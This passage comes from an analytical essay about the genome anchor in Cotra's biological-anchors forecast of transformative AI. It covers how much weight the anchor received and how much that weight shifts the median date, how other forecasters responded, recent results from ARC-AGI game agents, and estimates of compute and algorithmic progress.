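Contest entries are more informative, because they had to run offline on limited hardware. In June 2026, ARC Prize gave its first interim award to Tufa Labs, whose agent wrote and ran small programs to investigate each game. The agent used an open language model with 27 billion parameters, which is 36 times the number of bytes in the genome. The team found that hand-made tools made the agent perform worse and that better base models helped it. Tufa Labs later won the contest with a score of 72.56%.

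*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It used a language model with 176 billion parameters, pruned and compressed to run on a single graphics processor. The model's parameters did not change in response to the test games. The agent tried short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs.

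This is meta-learning in Cotra's sense, but people designed much of the agent's routine. ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard because their scores reflect their designers' intelligence as well as the model's.

Much smaller models have done well only on static puzzles. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, a tenth of genome size, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 7.8% for the Tiny Recursive Model. But the table shows that scores on static puzzles predict little about scores on games. Inkling 2 Small solved more than four-fifths of the puzzles but scored under 3% on the games.

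### What is left of the argument

Cotra's statement that no model could learn a complex new game in minutes was true in 2020 and is now false. She suggested that meta-learning had a poor record because models had been too small and horizons too short. That explanation has held up fairly well, at least on model size. The failure of models before 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether a network can acquire this ability through training, and clearly one can.

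This success is little evidence for the genome anchor, because the successful models do not resemble the one it describes. On the first reading of the anchor, the success should have come from a compact network with about 7.5e8 parameters. The systems of known size have at least 36 times as many, and they learned mostly by predicting text.

The same argument can start from a narrower premise, that no genome-sized model has learned new games at human speed. If the price of computation has halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the $2.7 million run would now cost about $500,000. Developers also have more reason to try, because a $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed. The lack of such a model therefore counts somewhat against the first reading. It is still weak evidence, because large language models already work and a developer who has one gains little by starting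 again with a compact design.

The second reading, in which a large network is trained mostly on fast feedback, fits the new results better. But so does the view that short horizons dominate, which makes the genome irrelevant. Choosing between them would require knowing how many game-length episodes were used to train a model like GPT-6 Astra. Hundreds of millions would be close to what the genome anchor predicts. If a few million were enough, as they were for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics, the genome would be a very loose upper limit on the number of episodes needed for skills learned in minutes, and the number needed for skills learned over years would remain unknown.

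## The ten percent weight and its effect on the forecast

Cotra's model put the median date for transformative AI at about 2052 and gave the genome anchor a weight of 10 percent. Removing the anchor would delay the median by only one to three years. Her assumptions about growth had a much larger effect. Correcting them in a later version of the model moved its median 13 years earlier.

### What a weight means

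Cotra weights each anchor by the probability that its distribution describes the least computation that would be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The genome anchor's 10% is therefore not the chance that a genome-sized model would work. If such a model would work but another method would work with less computation, the other method sets the minimum, and that case does not count toward the genome anchor's weight.

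She also interpreted the anchors broadly, so that any training run using an amount of computation well within an anchor's distribution would count as a success for that anchor, even if it looked nothing like her sketch. An ordinary language model that became transformative after 3e33 FLOP would count for the genome anchor. It would count almost as well for the medium-horizon network, whose median is only ten times higher, so the outcome would be little evidence of which weight was better.

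She began with the anchors that require the most computation. She thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's computation would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon network's would be. She divided the 80% among the long-horizon network and the four anchors that require less. That left 10% for the evolution anchor and 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low, in which case transformative AI does not arrive this century in her model.

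| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra | Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 20% | 15% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 30% | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 15% | 20% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 10% |
| None of them | higher | 10% | 10% |

Epoch AI gives different weights for the short-horizon and long-horizon networks. In Cotra's text, the weights of the three anchors that require the least computation add up to 35%, so the short-horizon network must have 20%.

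### Do the reasons support ten percent?

Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to quickly find an architecture that behaves like the genome and still scales like an ordinary network. She considered the genome a somewhat plausible guide to how much of an ordinary network's training needs long horizons, but did not think it "strongly privileged" over other guides.

These reasons support a ranking better than an exact weight. A weight of 2% would make the genome anchor less likely than the lifetime anchor, which she thought conflicted with most of what was known about machine learning. A weight of 25% would put it above the short-horizon network, although several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might well account for most of the computation. Any weight from about 5% to 15% would have fit her reasons equally well.

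She could have reached a similar figure without considering the genome. The short-horizon, genome, medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors have a combined weight of 75%, and their medians span seven orders of magnitude. Spreading the 75% evenly over that range gives about 11% for each order of magnitude.

Cotra said that the weights depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. She could see how someone might give the long-horizon network and everything requiring less computation a combined probability of one-third instead of 80%. If those weights all shrank in proportion, the genome anchor's weight would fall from 10% to about 4%.

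The absence of transformative AI in 2020 gave her almost no reason to lower the weight, because ruling out amounts of computation that companies could already afford removed less than 5% of the genome anchor's distribution. Her argument from video games did count against the anchor, but it has become much weaker since 2026. This change would justify a somewhat higher weight on the second reading, though it also makes the short-horizon network more likely.

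### What other forecasters did with the anchor

Some forecasters gave the genome anchor almost no weight. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn gave it 1% in all three versions of his forecast. In his best guess, he moved nine percentage points from the genome anchor and seven from the evolution anchor to the lifetime anchor and the three neural network anchors. His median date for transformative AI was 2036 in the best guess, 2032 in an aggressive version and 2041 in a more personal estimate. He advised readers to pay little attention to the exact weights in the personal estimate, because he had adjusted them to account for factors outside the model, such as pandemics and economic disruption.

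Most of the difference between his forecast and Cotra's came from other changes. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, while she assumed 2 to 3.5 years. His model would also run at about a third of the brain's speed instead of ten times that speed, which reduces the genome anchor's requirement by a factor of about 30, to about 1e32 FLOP. But a slower ordinary network also has fewer parameters and needs less data, so at α = 0.8 the medium-horizon network's requirement falls by a factor of about 500, to 6e31 FLOP. With a model that small, the genome anchor no longer requires less computation than the medium-horizon network.

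Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a 2022 discussion that he completely ignored the genome anchor. He also gave little credence to the lifetime and evolution anchors, because he thought the neural network anchors had a much better structure and were more likely to give the right answer. Even so, he had basically adopted the report's timeline when it came out, because the report agreed with his own model and worked out the consequences.

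When Cotra revised her views in August 2022, she moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One of her main reasons weakened the case for the genome anchor's long horizon, though none of them concerned the genome itself. She had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to count as transformative, and that the first models to do it might not need to learn new skills efficiently. If so, developers could train them without the years-long episodes that the genome anchor assumes. She still expected later systems to learn efficiently, so the anchor could remain relevant to them. She also concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated.

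David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to how the model combines its anchors. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he called the approach pragmatic and humble, but thought that averaging contradictory frameworks discards useful information. A standard alternative treats the estimates as separate measurements of one quantity and gives more weight to the more precise ones. For two normal distributions, the combined mean is then the average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance.

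This method would give the genome anchor much more influence, though Roodman's summary doesn't single it out. Suppose the genome anchor's distribution has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude and the medium-horizon network's has three. The genome anchor would then get 2.25 times the medium-horizon network's weight, compared with a third of it in Cotra's mixture, and their combined estimate would be about 6e33 FLOP. The narrower distribution would be a poor reason to trust the genome anchor more, because it is narrow mainly because Cotra entered the number of bytes in the genome as a known value. The two estimates also share an assumption about the brain's speed, so they are not independent.

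Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected every anchor, including the genome anchor. He argued that machines and brains use computation so differently that a figure for one is little guide to the other, and he expected AI to arrive by a route the report's inputs didn't describe. The design he mocked, however, was a network with 300 trillion parameters, the figure from the neural network anchors. *Biological Anchors* mentions a not entirely serious even-odds bet he made on 2030.

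Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied that the report estimated when one brute-force route would become affordable, without assuming that AI would come from the methods of 2020. Somebody might find a cheaper route first, so he considered the result a soft upper bound on the date. This defence of the whole framework did not rely on any one anchor, and it suits the genome anchor less well than the neural network anchors. An expensive route gives an upper bound only if people could take it, and on the first reading nobody knows how to build the compact model. On the second reading, the network is ordinary, but 3e33 FLOP is an upper bound only if a genome's worth of slow feedback is enough.

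### The forecast without the genome anchor

A rough version of Cotra's mixture shows how much the genome anchor's 10% weight mattered. It treats each anchor as a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, centred on her stated median, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude for the genome anchor and three for the others. With her weights, the mixture's median is about 9e34 FLOP. The table shows how the result changes when the genome anchor's ten percentage points go to other anchors, and when its weight changes while the other weights keep their proportions.

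| Change to the weights | Median requirement | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9e34 FLOP | none |
| Ten points shared among all other outcomes | 2e35 | 1 to 3 years later |
| Ten points to the short-horizon network | 5e34 | about 1 year earlier |
| Ten points to the medium-horizon network | 1.6e35 | 1 to 2 years later |
| Ten points to the long-horizon network | 6e35 | 3 to 6 years later |
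| Genome anchor at 2% | 1.8e35 | 1 to 2 years later |
| Genome anchor at 25% | 3e34 | 2 to 3 years earlier |

The dates follow from Cotra's assumptions about growth. Around 2050, spending in her model rises only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, while the price of computation halves every two and a half years, so the amount of computation that can be bought grows by 36% a year. The smaller shifts in the table apply if better algorithms are still halving the computation required every two years, which closes the gap by a factor of 1.9 a year, and the larger shifts apply if algorithms have reached their limit. Removing the genome anchor has almost the same effect with standard deviations of two or four orders of magnitude for most of the anchors.

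The anchor has so little effect because it lies close to the middle of the mixture, and removing ten percentage points of weight from near the centre of a wide distribution doesn't move the centre far. Scott Alexander writes similarly in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. The rough mixture is consistent with this, since its median is only three times the medium-horizon network's. Alexander doesn't mention the genome anchor, and counts five anchors instead of six.

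Changing the growth assumptions has a larger effect. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put forecasts from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model, keeping her anchors and weights. The tournament had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost about $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. With the superforecasters' figures for spending, prices and algorithms, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with about 47% by 2050 with Cotra's own figures. By 2023, newer data on spending and prices showed that some of the superforecasters' figures were too low.

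Daniel Kokotajlo changed Cotra's inputs one by one to values he thought more accurate, and arrived at a median of about 2030. One critic replied that if the same method can give either 2030 or 2050, people may be starting from an intuition and looking for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuition, though he agreed that intuitions play a central part. The criticism applies strongly to the weights, which nobody can measure, and less to prices, spending and algorithmic progress, where later data can show who was right.

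### How fast the requirement was supposed to fall

The 3e33 figure applies only to 2020 methods. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every three years, down to a minimum of 3e30, three orders of magnitude lower. That is about ten halvings, so at a steady pace the requirement would reach this minimum around 2050.

She set these limits separately for each anchor. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she reasoned that a requirement that is already very low leaves less room for further improvements, which should also be harder to find. The medium-horizon network's requirement therefore starts higher but falls faster, halving every two years. The two requirements meet at about 3e31 FLOP in 2040, when the medium-horizon network reaches its floor.

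On the same assumptions, a project could first afford the genome anchor's median in about 2042. In 2025, a project could spend $1 billion, which buys 4e26 FLOP at 4e17 FLOP per dollar. After that, spending doubles every two years and the price of computation halves every two and a half, so affordable computation grows by 87% a year and reaches 1.6e31 FLOP in 2042. By then the requirement would have fallen to 1.9e31 FLOP. The medium-horizon network becomes affordable at nearly the same time, which is another reason the forecast hardly depends on how Cotra divided the weight between the two.

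### The record of the forecast

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecast's growth assumptions with data collected by Epoch AI. The measure is effective computation, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, as had Tom Davidson in a 2023 extension of her model, but it grew 10.7-fold.

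Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year, or threefold, compared with about 30% in the forecasts. The computation in the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year, before counting better algorithms. If the expected 3.6-fold growth included 30% a year from algorithms, the forecast growth in computation alone was 2.8-fold, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were close on spending and prices but left out the growing length of training runs.

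Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on a study of image recognition. It found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 network to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not measure progress on it directly, the way they could on a fixed test. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that algorithmic progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 network had become an easy task.

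An error in a growth rate compounds. After five years, effective computation was about 230 times as high as the forecasts implied. Removing the genome anchor changes the median requirement by a factor of about 2.6, a difference that the error in growth produces in less than a year.

Davidson's version, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it, the median moved to 2030. Neither change involved the genome anchor.

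The original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Hobbhahn pointed out that it treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed numbers. Cotra expressed her uncertainty about the computation required with six distributions whose medians span 13 orders of magnitude, but her best-guess forecast left out uncertainty about the growth rates that turned out to matter most. She also ran separate aggressive and conservative forecasts, but these do not add that uncertainty to the best guess.

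Cotra's forecast could still prove accurate under her demanding definition of transformative AI, which one defender of the forecast still did not expect AI to meet until around 2045. Cotra's own expectations have moved much further. She later gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032 for a less demanding milestone. The 2020 model had put the probability of transformative AI at about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032.

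Alexander also argues that progress on long tasks has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds or minutes but have not transformed the world. But the anchor's horizon refers to how long feedback takes during training, which can differ from how long a task takes people. A model trained on quick feedback might still become transformative at a larger size.

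### How far away 3e33 is in 2026

Developers rarely publish the computation used in their largest training runs, but a rough estimate is possible. Training GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP. If the largest runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since then, the largest runs in late 2026 use about 2.5e27 FLOP. The genome anchor's estimate of 3e33 FLOP is more than a million times as much.

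Better algorithms narrow the gap considerably. If they have cut the requirement by a factor of three a year since 2020, it is now about 4e30 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times the compute used in the largest runs. Cotra expected it to fall only to 7.5e32 FLOP by 2026. On these figures, algorithms have already improved by nearly as much as she assumed they would for the genome anchor over the rest of the century.

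If both trends continue, the largest runs will meet the requirement in about 2030. If algorithmic progress stops once it has lowered the requirement to her floor of 3e30 FLOP, they will meet it in about 2032. Physical limits could delay this. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the power available to a network of American data centres by 2030 could support training runs of between 2e28 and 2e30 FLOP, and that chip production could support about 9e29. Even the highest of these figures is slightly below the floor.

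The measured gains come from existing tasks, and no one has measured progress on training with episodes that last for years, so it is doubtful that the gains apply to the training the genome anchor describes. A thousandfold reduction in computation would leave enough for only about two million of the anchor's two billion simulated lives. If the model still had to learn the 6.6e8 bits that the conserved DNA can hold, each life would have to supply about 330 bits, but a final reward for success or failure supplies at most one. Developers would need much richer feedback, a model that runs on less computation than a brain, or shorter horizons. Either of the last two would contradict an assumption that defines the anchor.

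The arrival date of transformative AI is unlikely to settle which anchor was right. Suppose a developer trains a transformative model at the end of 2028 with 3e28 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for the eight years after 2020, that is equivalent to about 2e32 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is within one standard deviation of the medians of the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors in the rough mixture. To tell them apart, we would need to know how the developer trained the model, especially how many long episodes it needed.
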